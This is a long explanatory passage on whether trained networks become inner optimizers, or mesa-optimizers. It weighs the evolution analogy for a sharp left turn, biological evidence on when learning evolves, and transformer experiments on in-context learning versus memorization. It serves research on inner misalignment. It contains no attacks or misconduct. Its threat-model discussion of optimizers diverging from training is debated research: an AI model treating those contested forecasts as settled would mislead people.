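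In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz questioned why the ratio should matter ("Why billions?") and suggested that an inner optimizer only needs to be better than the outer one at the relevant tasks. Pope answered that his conditions were for a leap with the same causes as the human one, and that he had not claimed to cover every way an inner optimizer might arise or go wrong. On that reading, the ratio affects how sudden the leap would be but is of little use for predicting whether training produces a searcher. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, for example, has no minimum ratio of inner to outer steps.

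### What counts as evidence

Mowshowitz also rejects Pope's conclusion that evolution provides no evidence. He imagines a history in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Anyone who learned of such a history would expect a smoother future for AI, so the actual history must be some evidence for a less smooth one.

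An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Pope takes Soares to believe that the human leap was almost certain if optimization processes have a general tendency to produce such leaps, and almost impossible if they don't. The leap would then be very strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks the leap would have happened whether or not the tendency exists, because culture was added to a process that discarded a billion updates per life. Both probabilities are then close to 1, so the leap provides almost no evidence for the tendency. Pope considers Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible. They disagree about how inevitable the human leap was, and neither has a way of measuring that.

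If evolution built brains that learn and plan largely because a genome is too small to store a good response to every situation, planners would have evolved whether or not optimizers in general favor internal search. Planning animals would then be weak evidence about networks with billions of weights. They are better evidence if planning evolved for reasons unrelated to genome size, such as food that appears in a new place every day. Biologists would need to separate these explanations before anyone could say how much the existence of planning animals supports a forecast about training.

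### Cultural transmission

Pope's account requires that animals before humans passed on almost nothing of what they learned. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this, pointing out that animals teach and imitate, pass on hormones and microbes, and leave behind altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Because so many species have found ways around the genetic bottleneck, Kulveit doubts that evolution left such a huge, easy gain untouched until humans. A commenter answered that dams and hormones do not accumulate improvements as human speech does. The commenter thought Pope's argument would still hold if it referred to a lack of cumulative improvement instead of a total loss of learning.

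Kulveit suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, running on many brains at once, through which people discovered fire, trade and symbolic communication. The decisive step may then have been a small set of first ideas rather than an increase in how much each generation could pass to the next. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* draws on Kulveit's objection that there is no consensus about which human innovation made the difference. The lack of consensus weakens Pope's conclusion, which depends on knowing the cause of the human leap well enough to say that training lacks it.

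Byrnes finds a related gap in Pope's explanation. He writes that scientific progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and build on those without limit, whereas Pope mainly covers transmission. Language models already absorb human ideas on a large scale, so a future system that added selection and open-ended accumulation could still advance suddenly. Byrnes still agrees with Pope on the main question and considers evolution too different from the likely training of AGI to support detailed lessons.

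Culture has a counterpart in each correspondence. A new language model usually starts from random weights, as Pope notes, but it trains on human-written text that changes only slowly. If a lifetime corresponds to a training run, learning from this text is like a young animal learning from its elders. If a lifetime corresponds to a context window, culture is any text that a user or another model puts into the input.

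The dispute over culture, however, has little bearing on whether planners arise. Accumulated culture helps explain what human planners have achieved, but not why evolution produced animals that plan. The mice that Pereira and colleagues tested had no tradition of maze-solving to draw on, yet they chose short routes through new mazes. Kulveit, despite his criticism of Pope, regards genes and brains as a reasonably good metaphor for a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer.

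### Written reasoning, memory and continual learning

Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them to do this with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each problem is an episode, and the reward depends on the final result. The episode and the context window then cover the same text. This makes the comparison with a lifetime closer, because the model can do a great deal of computation before it is scored, and the score may be a single number, like an animal's count of offspring.

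Gradient descent can still adjust the weights in response to each step of the written reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot encode an animal's experiences in its genes. Unlike a newborn animal, the model also begins every problem with all the knowledge it gained from earlier ones. Long reasoning gives an inner search more time to run, but showing that a model plans in such text requires separate evidence.

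Byrnes has since used a thought experiment to argue that extra time is not enough. He imagines a model whose training data contained no linear algebra, with a textbook on the subject in its context window. The concepts build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive processing steps it can perform for each token it writes. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to understand the book, because it would have to make sense of all the unfamiliar material again at every token. A person would gradually understand it as the connections in their brain changed.

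His critics reply that writing removes the limit on consecutive steps, since the result of one pass through the layers becomes input for the next. Byrnes counters that the model's notes are just more pages of the same incomprehensible textbook. The critics suggest that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. The experiment would settle much of this dispute, but neither side had results from it. The boundary between context and weights may be less sharp than the argument assumes. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that text in the context can affect part of a transformer in the same way as a small, temporary change to its weights.

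Models usually lose everything they learned in a conversation once it ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person cannot form new lasting memories. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that saved notes that the model rereads later can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

Whether such notes lengthen a model's life depends on how developers train it. If they score each session separately, training doesn't favor notes that will be useful in later sessions, and each session remains a separate life. If the model instead writes notes after one task, receives them at the start of another, and earns a reward that depends on both tasks, gradient descent selects for performance over the whole sequence, so the life includes both tasks. Notes that one model leaves for a different model are closer to culture.

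Continual learning in the stricter sense means that the weights keep changing while people use the system. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), Patel thought the lack of it was a major obstacle that would take more than a few years to overcome, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Some methods already do a version of this by training a model further on long inputs as it processes them. NVIDIA describes one called TTT-E2E. In experiments with models of 3 billion parameters, its developers found no point at which longer inputs stopped helping.

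If people write the rule for these updates, continual learning favors Byrnes's correspondence. Training never ends, but the learner is still an algorithm that its developers chose. But gradient descent could shape the rule instead. One commenter on Byrnes's 2021 essay expected reinforcement learning eventually to influence how a network changes its own weights. An outer process would then produce a learner that keeps working after that process stops, as evolution did with brains. A life would correspond to the period in which the network updates itself.

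## Which kinds of unpredictability favor learning in animals

Learning helps an animal only if the world stays stable long enough for it to act on its experience, so the common description of learning as an adaptation to a changing world is only half right. In 1991, the behavioral ecologist David Stephens published a model that separates two kinds of regularity. Between-generation persistence is how well the parents' environment predicts the offspring's, and within-generation persistence is how well today's environment predicts tomorrow's during one life. In the model, selection favors learning when between-generation persistence is low and within-generation persistence is high.

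Learning here means something narrower than phenotypic plasticity. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* defines it as a change in behavior due to remembered sensory experience. The water flea does not learn to grow its helmet, because natural selection shaped that particular response over many generations. A bird that learns to press a lever for food acquires a response its ancestors never needed.

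### The two kinds of persistence

The forager that looks for food in the left or right arm of a maze can illustrate the four combinations.

| | Today predicts tomorrow well | Today predicts tomorrow poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Parents' environment predicts offspring's poorly** | Learning pays. A coin toss picks the arm for each generation, and the food stays there for life. | A fixed response is as good as any. A coin toss picks the arm every day. |
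| **Parents' environment predicts offspring's well** | A fixed response pays. The food is always on the left. | A fixed response pays. The food moves at random, but in every generation it is on the left on 70 percent of days. |

Suppose a forager lives for 100 days and can find one meal a day. If the food stays in one arm for life but the arm differs at random between generations, a forager that always turns left averages 50 meals. One that returns to wherever the food last was can miss only the first day's meal, so it averages 99.5. If the food is on the left in every generation, the forager with the inborn habit of turning left gets all 100 meals, while the learner may still miss its first.

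When the food moves at random every day, yesterday's location contains no information about today's. With a fair coin, both foragers find food half the time, so even a tiny cost of learning favors the fixed habit. With food on the left on 70 percent of days, the habit succeeds 70 percent of the time, while the forager that follows yesterday's result succeeds on

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of days

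The learner does worse here even if memory carries no fitness penalty, because it abandons the better arm after every unlucky day. A forager that kept a long tally would eventually discover the bias and do about as well as one that followed the habit, but no better. Keeping a tally would help if the favored arm differed between generations. The daily location would still be random, but the odds would stay the same for life, so a learner could use them.

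### Selection experiments with fruit flies

Comparing living species is a poor way to test this theory. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that such comparisons rely on assumptions about past environments that are often impossible to check. Experiments on fruit flies can test the theory more directly, because a generation can take as little as two weeks and the experimenter controls what changes and when.

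Kawecki's laboratory developed the basic method. In each generation, flies could lay eggs on two substrates, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. One of them also contained quinine, which is bitter but which flies cannot smell. Three hours later, the researchers gave the flies fresh substrates without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which fruit had been bitter therefore left more descendants. The fruit with quinine alternated between generations, so an inherited preference for orange would have been wrong in every other generation.

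The original population showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations had evolved a strong learned response. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training, but the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. They still avoided the fruit that had been bitter after three hours, whereas unselected flies lost most of their response within an hour. The selected flies were also better at avoiding an odor that the researchers had paired with violent shaking.

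This design favored learning throughout, so it could not show which pattern of change was responsible. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) adapted the method to vary the reliability of experience and the fixity of the best action separately. Reliability is how often a fly's experience points to the better choice, and fixity is how often the same choice is best.

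Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), reports that whether flies had evolved to learn after 30 generations depended on both how reliable experience was and how reliable a fixed behavior was. According to Hollis and Guillette's summary in *Associative Learning in Insects*, learning emerged only where experience was more reliable than a fixed behavior. For example, if a bitter taste correctly marks the worse fruit 90 percent of the time and orange is the better fruit 60 percent of the time, flies should learn. If orange is better 95 percent of the time, they should evolve a fixed preference for orange, even though their experience is as reliable as before.

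The rule does not always hold over short periods. In a related experiment, the same fruit was the good one in every generation, but populations that could use experience still evolved better learning. This is probably because an inborn preference takes time to become strong, and learning helps until then.

A second experiment from the thesis, published with Stephens in 2014, tested what kind of learning evolves. Over 40 generations, the experimenters paired the bitter taste with particular odors, particular colors, both or neither, and controlled how reliable each signal was. Flies became better at learning about odors in populations where odors were reliable, and about colors where colors were reliable. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) cites this as support for the idea that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what it can learn. The result is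 compatible with the more general improvement in Kawecki's flies, whose ability carried over from a bitter taste to shaking, because both of those tests required learning about odors.

Hollis and Guillette question whether such experiments explain the origin of learning. If learning evolves only under certain conditions, some insects should lack it, but researchers have found associative learning, the linking of a cue with what follows it, in many kinds of insects. Hollis and Guillette found it even in larval antlions, which sit and wait for prey. They suggest that the ability comes with having a nervous system, and that models such as Stephens's describe when selection overrides it. Their survey lists no studies of mayflies, termites and several other orders, so the claim that all insects learn goes beyond the evidence. But the unselected flies in Kawecki's laboratory could already learn,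 so selection there improved an existing ability instead of creating one.

### Simulations of evolved learning

A simulation can start without a useful ability to learn. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 foragers. Each forager had a ten-node neural network that predicted the quality of a food item from a cue, such as its color or smell. It inherited all 33 weights and baseline values of this network, but four of the weights could change during its life:

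change in weight = L × (actual quality − predicted quality) × signal through that connection

The learning rate L was also heritable. A forager lived for 500 time steps and spent the first few steps sampling food and adjusting its network, without gaining energy. At every later step, it received five food items and ate the one with the highest predicted quality. Its expected number of offspring was proportional to the energy it gathered.

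The environment stayed constant during each life. Between generations, the cue that marked the best food shifted by a small or large amount, every 1, 10 or 100 generations. Populations that could not learn were able to keep up with small, rare shifts through genetic change. They chose food almost as well as learners did and gathered more energy because they spent no time sampling. With a large shift every generation, however, they obtained only about 41 percent of the energy available from the best item on offer, the same as they would have obtained by choosing at random.

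Kozielska and Weissing then let the length of the learning period evolve. It settled at a median of about 17 steps when the environment changed every generation, and fell toward zero when small changes came every 100 generations. The frequency and size of the changes therefore affected whether foragers learned, but had little effect on the length of the learning period or the resulting performance where learning persisted.

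Getting learning started was harder. A random network gains little from a few adjustments, so the learning period could shrink to zero before the network was good enough to benefit. To avoid this, Kozielska and Weissing fixed the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations, then let it evolve for another 50,000. Their main results therefore show when selection keeps learning that is already established.

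Even with this help, populations in the same environment sometimes evolved differently. Some lost learning although keeping it could have given them higher fitness. Kozielska and Weissing suspect that these populations had evolved networks that were poor at learning, but the system was too complex for them to prove it. In some cases, learning disappeared and later evolved again. So conditions that favor learning make it more likely to evolve but don't guarantee that it will, even over tens of thousands of generations.

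A greater need for learning can also make learning harder. Learning evolved less easily when only a narrow range of cues marked good food. Kozielska and Weissing had expected stronger selection for learning in this case, because a wrong choice was more harmful. Their explanation is that most of the food sampled at random was almost worthless, so a young forager learned little from it about where the good food was.

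*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) varied the other kind of persistence. Its simulated agents predicted the value of foods from their ingredients, and the ingredients' values switched between two sets at random times during an agent's life. Every agent began with estimates halfway between the two sets. A genetic algorithm, which copies the best agents with small mutations, evolved the rule agents used to update their estimates.

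When switches were very rare, a low learning rate evolved, since agents had plenty of time to adjust. As switches became more frequent, the evolved rate rose quickly to a peak, then declined slowly to zero. To see why, suppose an ingredient is worth +1 in one set and −1 in the other. An agent that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1. An agent that predicts the last value it saw has a squared error of 4 after a switch and 0 otherwise. If switches happen with probability p at each step, its average squared error is 4p, so it does better than the first agent only when p is below ¼. Smaller adjustments can still help above that, but at p = ½ the last value gives no information about the next one, and the best estimate is the fixed average.

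Unreliable feedback had a similar effect. The evolved learning rate fell as the researchers added noise to the observed food values. When the two sets of values were also fairly similar, the rate reached zero, because errors from learning would have done more harm than ignoring the switches. This agrees with the fruit-fly result on the reliability of experience, although here noise and rapid change within a life made experience less reliable.

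### Variation over time and across places

Change between generations can also favor a flexible type that leaves fewer offspring on average. Suppose a specialist leaves 2 offspring in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, an average of 1.25, while a flexible type leaves 1.1 every year. If good and bad years alternate, 100 specialists become 200 after the first year and 100 again after the second. After ten years there are still 100 specialists, while 100 of the flexible type have grown to about 259.

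Growth over successive years multiplies, so the geometric mean determines which type does better in the long run. For the specialist it is

√(2 × 0.5) = 1

Now suppose that good and bad conditions exist every year in different places, and half of each type's members live in each kind of place. The specialist's successes and failures are averaged within the same year, so its numbers are multiplied each year by the ordinary average of 1.25. After ten years there are about 931 specialists, and the flexible type is far behind. Flexibility therefore has to raise the average number of offspring to win when conditions vary across places, but when they vary over time it can win even with a lower average, by avoiding very bad years.

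Variation between days within one life acts more like variation between places, because an animal can make up for a bad day with a good one before it reproduces. The penalty for inconsistency applies mainly to changes that last long enough to affect a whole generation at once. Learning deals best with changes of this kind that also leave conditions steady during each life.

However, an inborn generalist that does tolerably well in all conditions could also leave 1.1 offspring every year without being flexible. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for giving up some average success in exchange for less variation, which is possible even when no experience or cue indicates what kind of year is coming. Evidence that a variable environment favored steady reproduction is therefore not enough to show that it favored learning.

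When conditions vary from place to place, the value of learning depends on how animals move. If offspring stay where their parents lived, conditions persist between generations, and specialists can adapt to each place. Learning about local conditions is more useful when offspring scatter. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) compared foragers that judge a habitat by the patches they have already visited with foragers that follow inherited rules for leaving a patch, under variation in both space and time. This kind of learning also requires regularity, because earlier patches help a forager predict the next one only if the patches in a habitat resemble each other.

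### Predictable and random temperatures

*Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* (Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues, 2025) tested whether predictable and random temperature changes make fruit flies more flexible. The researchers kept nine populations for 11 generations, three in each of three temperature regimes. The first regime was a constant 27 °C. The second rose and fell between 21 and 33 °C in the same daily cycle. The third used the same temperatures, but the researchers shuffled their order every Monday.

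Vinton and colleagues reared flies from every population at 27 °C for two generations to isolate inherited changes, then tested their offspring at five temperatures. After ten generations, flies from the predictable regime lived longer than the others, and flies from the random regime laid about 25 percent fewer eggs than those from the constant regime. But survival and egg-laying declined with rising temperature in much the same way in all three groups, so the populations had evolved different average survival and fertility but not different plasticity.

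This is evidence against a general rule that variable environments select for plasticity, but a weak test of Stephens's model. The experiment measured physical responses to heat rather than learning, and ran for about a third as many generations as the first Dunlap and Stephens experiment. The temperature also changed 112 times in each two-week generation, so parents and offspring experienced the same range of conditions, and a fixed heat tolerance might have suited both. The random regime was also partly predictable, because each shuffled sequence repeated every day until the following Monday.

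### The premise that biology supports

The theory and experiments support the view that selection tends to favor learning when the best action changes between generations but an individual's experience remains a reliable guide to it, provided that the benefits of learning outweigh its disadvantages. Environmental change alone is not enough. Dunlap and colleagues describe a consensus that both the predictability and the timescale of change matter, but note that the definition of "change" varies between models. Anyone claiming that varied training favors learning likewise has to specify what differs between tasks and what stays the same within each one.

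The premise is about learning and does not extend to planning. A fly can avoid a fruit because it was bitter three hours ago without representing what will happen to its eggs. The agents in Giannakakis and colleagues' prediction task only corrected their estimates of food values. Kozielska and Weissing's foragers come closer to search, since they compared five items by predicted quality and took the best. But Kozielska and Weissing built that comparison into every forager, including those that could not learn, so evolution shaped the predictions but not the way foragers compared them.

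## Task variety and learning from context in trained networks

If a context window corresponds to a life, the biological rule about when selection favors learning becomes a prediction about training. Change between generations corresponds to variety across training sequences, meaning how much the right answer differs from one sequence to the next. Persistence within a generation corresponds to consistency within a sequence, meaning how well its earlier part predicts the rest.

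Suppose that every training document contains an invented word for "yes". If all the documents use the same word, the weights can store it. If each document uses its own word throughout, the network has to learn the word from the input. If the word changes at random in every sentence, earlier sentences don't help the network predict it.

### Stability and reliable cues

Ku and colleagues tested this prediction in a study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They trained small transformers on two tasks and, in each, separately varied how much the environment changed between weight updates and how reliable the information in each input was.

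In the sinusoid task, the network receives ten points from a sine wave and predicts the wave's height at another position. To make the cues less reliable, Ku and colleagues added noise to the ten points, with a variance of up to 1.5. That is more than enough to obscure waves whose amplitude lies between 0.5 and 1.5. After each update, they changed the wave's amplitude and phase by the rule

new value = a × previous value + (1 − a) × random value

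With a = 0, every update brings an unrelated wave. With a = 1, the wave never changes.

The other task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. At any point in training, each character has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The network receives two labeled images and must label a third, which shows the same character as one of the two. It can copy the label from the matching image or recall it from its weights. The labels in the input are correct 50 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the run. Stability again ranges from 0, where a hidden label is as likely to flip as to stay at each update, to 1, where it never flips.

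Ku and colleagues combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of cue reliability in each task. A further nine settings varied the number of characters, and they trained three networks for every setting, which made 819 training runs in all. To find out what a network relied on, they gave it inputs that contradicted the current environment and calculated

preference for context = error against stored answer / (error against stored answer + error against context's answer)

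If the network's output is off by 0.9 from the answer its training environment implies and by 0.1 from the answer the input implies, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the network follows its input, and a score near 0 means it follows its weights.

The results mostly fit the biological rule. In the sinusoid task, reliance on context was strong when the wave changed quickly and the points were accurate, and it fell steeply as the wave became more stable. In the Omniglot task, reliance on context depended mainly on cue reliability as long as stability was below 0.95, and it collapsed only when the labels were almost permanent.

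The labels probably had to be so stable because there were so many characters. Each update scored 128 queries, so each character was queried about once every 13 updates. At a stability of 0.95, a label has a 2.5 percent chance of flipping at each update, and after 13 updates it matches its earlier value only about 76 percent of the time. Perfectly remembering the earlier label would therefore be less accurate than copying from an input that is right 80 percent of the time. At a stability of 0.999, the remembered label would be right about 99 percent of the time.

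The sinusoid results are harder to interpret because the updating rule changes two things. Averaging each new wave with the previous one slows the changes, but it also pulls the amplitudes and phases toward the middle of their ranges. In the long run, their spread shrinks to √((1 − a)/(1 + a)) of its original value, which is one third at a = 0.8. Part of the shift toward the weights may therefore have come from the waves being more alike rather than changing more slowly. The Omniglot task avoids this problem because, over a long enough run, each label is 0 about as often as 1 at any stability below 1.

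In one Omniglot experiment, the networks still relied strongly on context when the labels never changed and the input was always correct. This contradicts the biological prediction that selection favors a fixed response in such conditions, since the ability to learn has drawbacks of its own. Ku and colleagues suggest that using context may carry almost no penalty for a transformer that already has the ability, or that memorizing 1,623 labels may be too hard to learn. A network that already copies correct labels also makes almost no errors, so gradient descent does little to make it memorize them.

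### Which strategy comes first

Networks often change strategy during training. In the Omniglot task with very stable labels, they first relied on context and gradually came to rely on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental trigger becomes inborn. Conrad Waddington demonstrated genetic assimilation in 1953 by exposing fruit fly pupae to heat, which made some of them grow wings without a cross-vein. He bred only from those flies until he had a lineage that grew such wings without the heat.

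In the sinusoid task at a stability of 0.8, the order was the opposite. The networks first used an approximate wave stored in their weights and later came to rely on the ten points, most strongly when the points were accurate.

Ku and colleagues propose that networks start with whichever strategy is easier to learn, relying on context or relying on weights. They measured each strategy's difficulty by adding up the loss over a training run in an environment that strongly favored it. The environment favoring context changed constantly and had perfect cues, while the one favoring weights never changed and had useless cues. Relying on context was easier to learn in the Omniglot task, where the network only has to find the matching image and copy its label. Relying on weights was easier in the sinusoid task, where a single stored wave is a fair first guess and using the points in context requires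 something like regression.

To test this explanation, they made memorizing easier by reducing the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100, with a stability of 0.999 and cues that were 95 percent reliable. Networks trained on the full set favored context throughout, while those trained on 100 characters started with a score below 0.2 and switched to context later.

The late switch is a little surprising, since a memory that kept up with the labels should have been right more often than the cues. A possible reason is that the researchers steadily lowered the learning rate after a short warm-up, a schedule that natural selection doesn't have. At this stability each label lasts 2,000 updates on average, so it flips about 25 times in a run, and the weights would have adjusted more slowly to later flips.

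### One environment per batch or many

In each of these runs, all 128 sequences in a batch came from the same environment. Similarly, a change in the weather usually affects a whole biological population at once. In ordinary pretraining, however, a batch mixes text from many subjects, authors and kinds of problem, and the update reduces the average loss over all of them.

Mixing environments within a batch limits how well a network can perform without using context. Suppose that the right answer to a question is +1 in half of the environments and −1 in the other half. In a mixed batch, the two halves push the answer stored in the weights in opposite directions, so at best it settles at 0, with a squared error of 1. If the environments instead arrive in blocks of a thousand updates each, the stored answer can move to the right value after each switch and stay there for most of the block, so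 the error is small except after a switch. Using context therefore reduces error much more when the environments are mixed than when they come in long blocks.

This limits which of Ku and colleagues' findings carry over to language models. Their most volatile setting is fairly close to ordinary pretraining, because each update is small and the weights in effect average over many batches. Their findings about stability have no direct counterpart in pretraining, because a shuffled dataset isn't divided into successive environments that could resemble each other. Those findings are more relevant to continual learning, where data arrive in order.

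Training with one environment per batch is also an incomplete model of a population. The effect of a bad year multiplies through all later generations, which is why biologists use the geometric mean. A network's updates add up instead, and later ones can undo the damage from a bad batch.

With mixed batches, variety depends mainly on the number of tasks and how often each one recurs. A network trained many times on the same few tasks can learn the memorizing strategy that Wurgaft and colleagues describe, using the input only to identify a task it has stored. This is also a form of in-context learning, but it fails on any task that was not in training.

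### How many tasks a network can memorize

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the number of tasks at which a general method replaces this kind of recognition. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network received up to 16 examples, each pairing eight inputs with a noisy version of their weighted sum, and had to predict the sum for new inputs. Each sequence in a batch had its own task, drawn from a fixed set.

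They compared the networks with ideal versions of the two strategies. The memorizing predictor averages all the tasks in the set, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the examples while keeping the weights small. It works for any list of eight numbers.

With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks rose, they moved gradually toward ridge regression. To test whether this shift was only due to too little training, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of data for each task. More data made the networks more like the memorizing predictor with up to 16,384 tasks, but more like ridge regression with 32,768 or more. At 32,768 tasks, each task had already appeared in about 3,900 sequences, and a network could have lowered its training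 loss by memorizing the tasks.

The threshold varied with the network and the problem. A smaller network reached it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. On larger problems, the threshold was roughly 32,000 tasks with 16 inputs and roughly 65,000 with 32. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. Raventós and colleagues did not know how to count the tasks in ordinary text, so these numbers don't show whether a language model's training is varied enough.

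Later experiments showed that such a threshold can come from a race during training between memorizing and learning a general method. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them, while those trained on more learned a method that worked on new chains. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some learned the general method early and others had not learned it after 50,000 updates.

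Gibson and colleagues then slowed learning in the part of the network that the general method needs, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold number of tasks roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. The number of tasks required therefore depends on how quickly the network learns each method relative to the other, as well as on the tasks themselves.

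People show a similar sensitivity to variety. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task. The diversity and redundancy of the training examples affected whether learners generalized the rule or recalled past examples, and the effects were very similar in people and transformers. The people learned during a single experiment, without any selection between generations. Networks may therefore match the biological rule because any good learner has to respond to these statistics, whether or not training resembles evolution.

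### When learning from context fades

Raventós and colleagues thought that networks above their threshold would keep improving at new tasks for as long as training lasted. Wurgaft and colleagues found otherwise in their urn task. Even with many tasks, their networks drifted slowly toward memorizing. Their formula for the odds of memorizing also predicts when the drift reaches the halfway point:

T = (memorizing's extra complexity / (γ × memorizing's advantage in loss))^(1/(1−α))

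If α were 0.5, for example, the exponent would be 2, and doubling the extra complexity would quadruple the training time. Adding tasks makes memorizing more complex, so the time grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which the experiments confirmed. With enough tasks, both strategies make nearly the same predictions, so the advantage in loss approaches zero and the general method may last indefinitely. Across 72 combinations of task and network settings, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression and an average rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task.

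Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing without fitting any constants. They studied the same urn task in the form of documents, with topics in place of urns and tokens in place of balls. The data needed to learn the general method do not depend on the number of topics. Memorizing requires an estimate of every token's frequency in every topic. In their theory, the loss that remains above that of a perfect memorizer is about

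1 / (2 × training tokens per frequency to be estimated)

With 32 possible tokens and 512 topics, there are 15,872 frequencies to estimate. With ten training tokens per frequency, the remaining loss is about 0.05, and with a hundred it is about 0.005. Doubling the number of topics doubles the data needed for memorizing but not for the general method, so variety lengthens the period in which the general method is ahead. Transformers trained on such documents followed the predicted curves closely and lost their ability to handle new topics as they specialized.

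A network can keep the general method permanently if it lacks the capacity to memorize the chains instead. Gibson and colleagues found signs of a second, higher threshold in the number of chains, above which their networks would never memorize them because they could not store and retrieve so many. Below that threshold, the general method lasted longer as the number of chains approached it. The researchers had to infer the threshold from this trend, since no training run is long enough to rule out a later switch to memorization. Storage capacity plays a similar role in these networks to genome size in evolution.

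These results suggest that whether a network keeps the general method depends on how the number of tasks compares with the length of training and the capacity of the network, rather than on a single threshold. Large networks trained for a long time on the same tasks will tend to lose the general method, even if the tasks are quite varied.

Learning from context can give way to a strategy other than plain memory. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. As in Ku and colleagues' Omniglot task, the input contained two labeled characters and a query that matched one of them, but here each class kept the same label throughout training. Learning from context appeared early, coexisted with another strategy between about 3 million and 20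 million training sequences, and then faded.

The other strategy was a hybrid that used both memory and context. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had label 25, and a test input swaps them. A network that learns from context labels X as 25. A network using the hybrid strategy has learned in training that X goes with 24, so it finds 24 in the input and copies it. If 24 is missing from the input, this network does barely better than chance, so it depends on the context even for pairings it has memorized.

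Singh and colleagues also assigned new labels in every sequence, so that only learning from context could succeed. The networks learned very slowly, although a greater need for the ability should have made it appear sooner. They learned quickly when the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. Both strategies use that layer, so training on data that allow both had been building a component that learning from context requires. Similarly, in Kozielska and Weissing's simulated foragers, learning evolved less easily in some of the conditions where it should have been most valuable.

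Learning from context lasted when Singh and colleagues made a small change to the data. They had been using different drawings of the same character for the query and its match. When they made the two images identical, matching became easier, and the ability to learn from context showed no sign of fading in either the small networks or a 12-layer one. The labels were as permanent as before, so greater consistency within each sequence was enough to sustain the ability, as the biological rule would suggest.

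### Whether in-context learning is mesa-optimization

None of these experiments requires a network to search for anything. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim that in-context learning involves an internal optimizer, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They write that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", citing Hubinger and colleagues for the idea.

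Their argument starts from attention, the operation by which a transformer compares the current item with earlier ones and combines information from them according to how well they match. Suppose that the input contains n examples, each with an input x and an answer y, and that the task is to find weights that turn one into the other. Starting from weights of zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error leads to the prediction

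(η/n) × the sum over all examples of y × (x · query)

where η is the learning rate and x · query measures how well an example's input matches the query. A layer of linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out a normalizing step, can compute exactly this sum.

For instance, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3, and a learning rate of 0.4, the gradient step moves the weight from 0 to 2, which gives a prediction of 6. The attention layer multiplies each answer by its match with the query and adds the results, 2 × 3 and 4 × 6, to get 30. It then multiplies 30 by 0.4/2, which also gives 6.

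To test whether training produces this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples, using a batch of new problems at every update. The trained weights matched the construction, apart from differences in scale that don't affect the output. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, because they had also learned to correct for the shape of the error surface. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

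In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) extended the claim to networks that predict the next item in a synthetic sequence. Their theory required early layers to join each item with the one before it, and in trained networks they could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. However, a simpler pattern-matching circuit would also need to join items this way. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) explores the same idea for classification, and its title proposes that transformers may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that works with similarities between examples.

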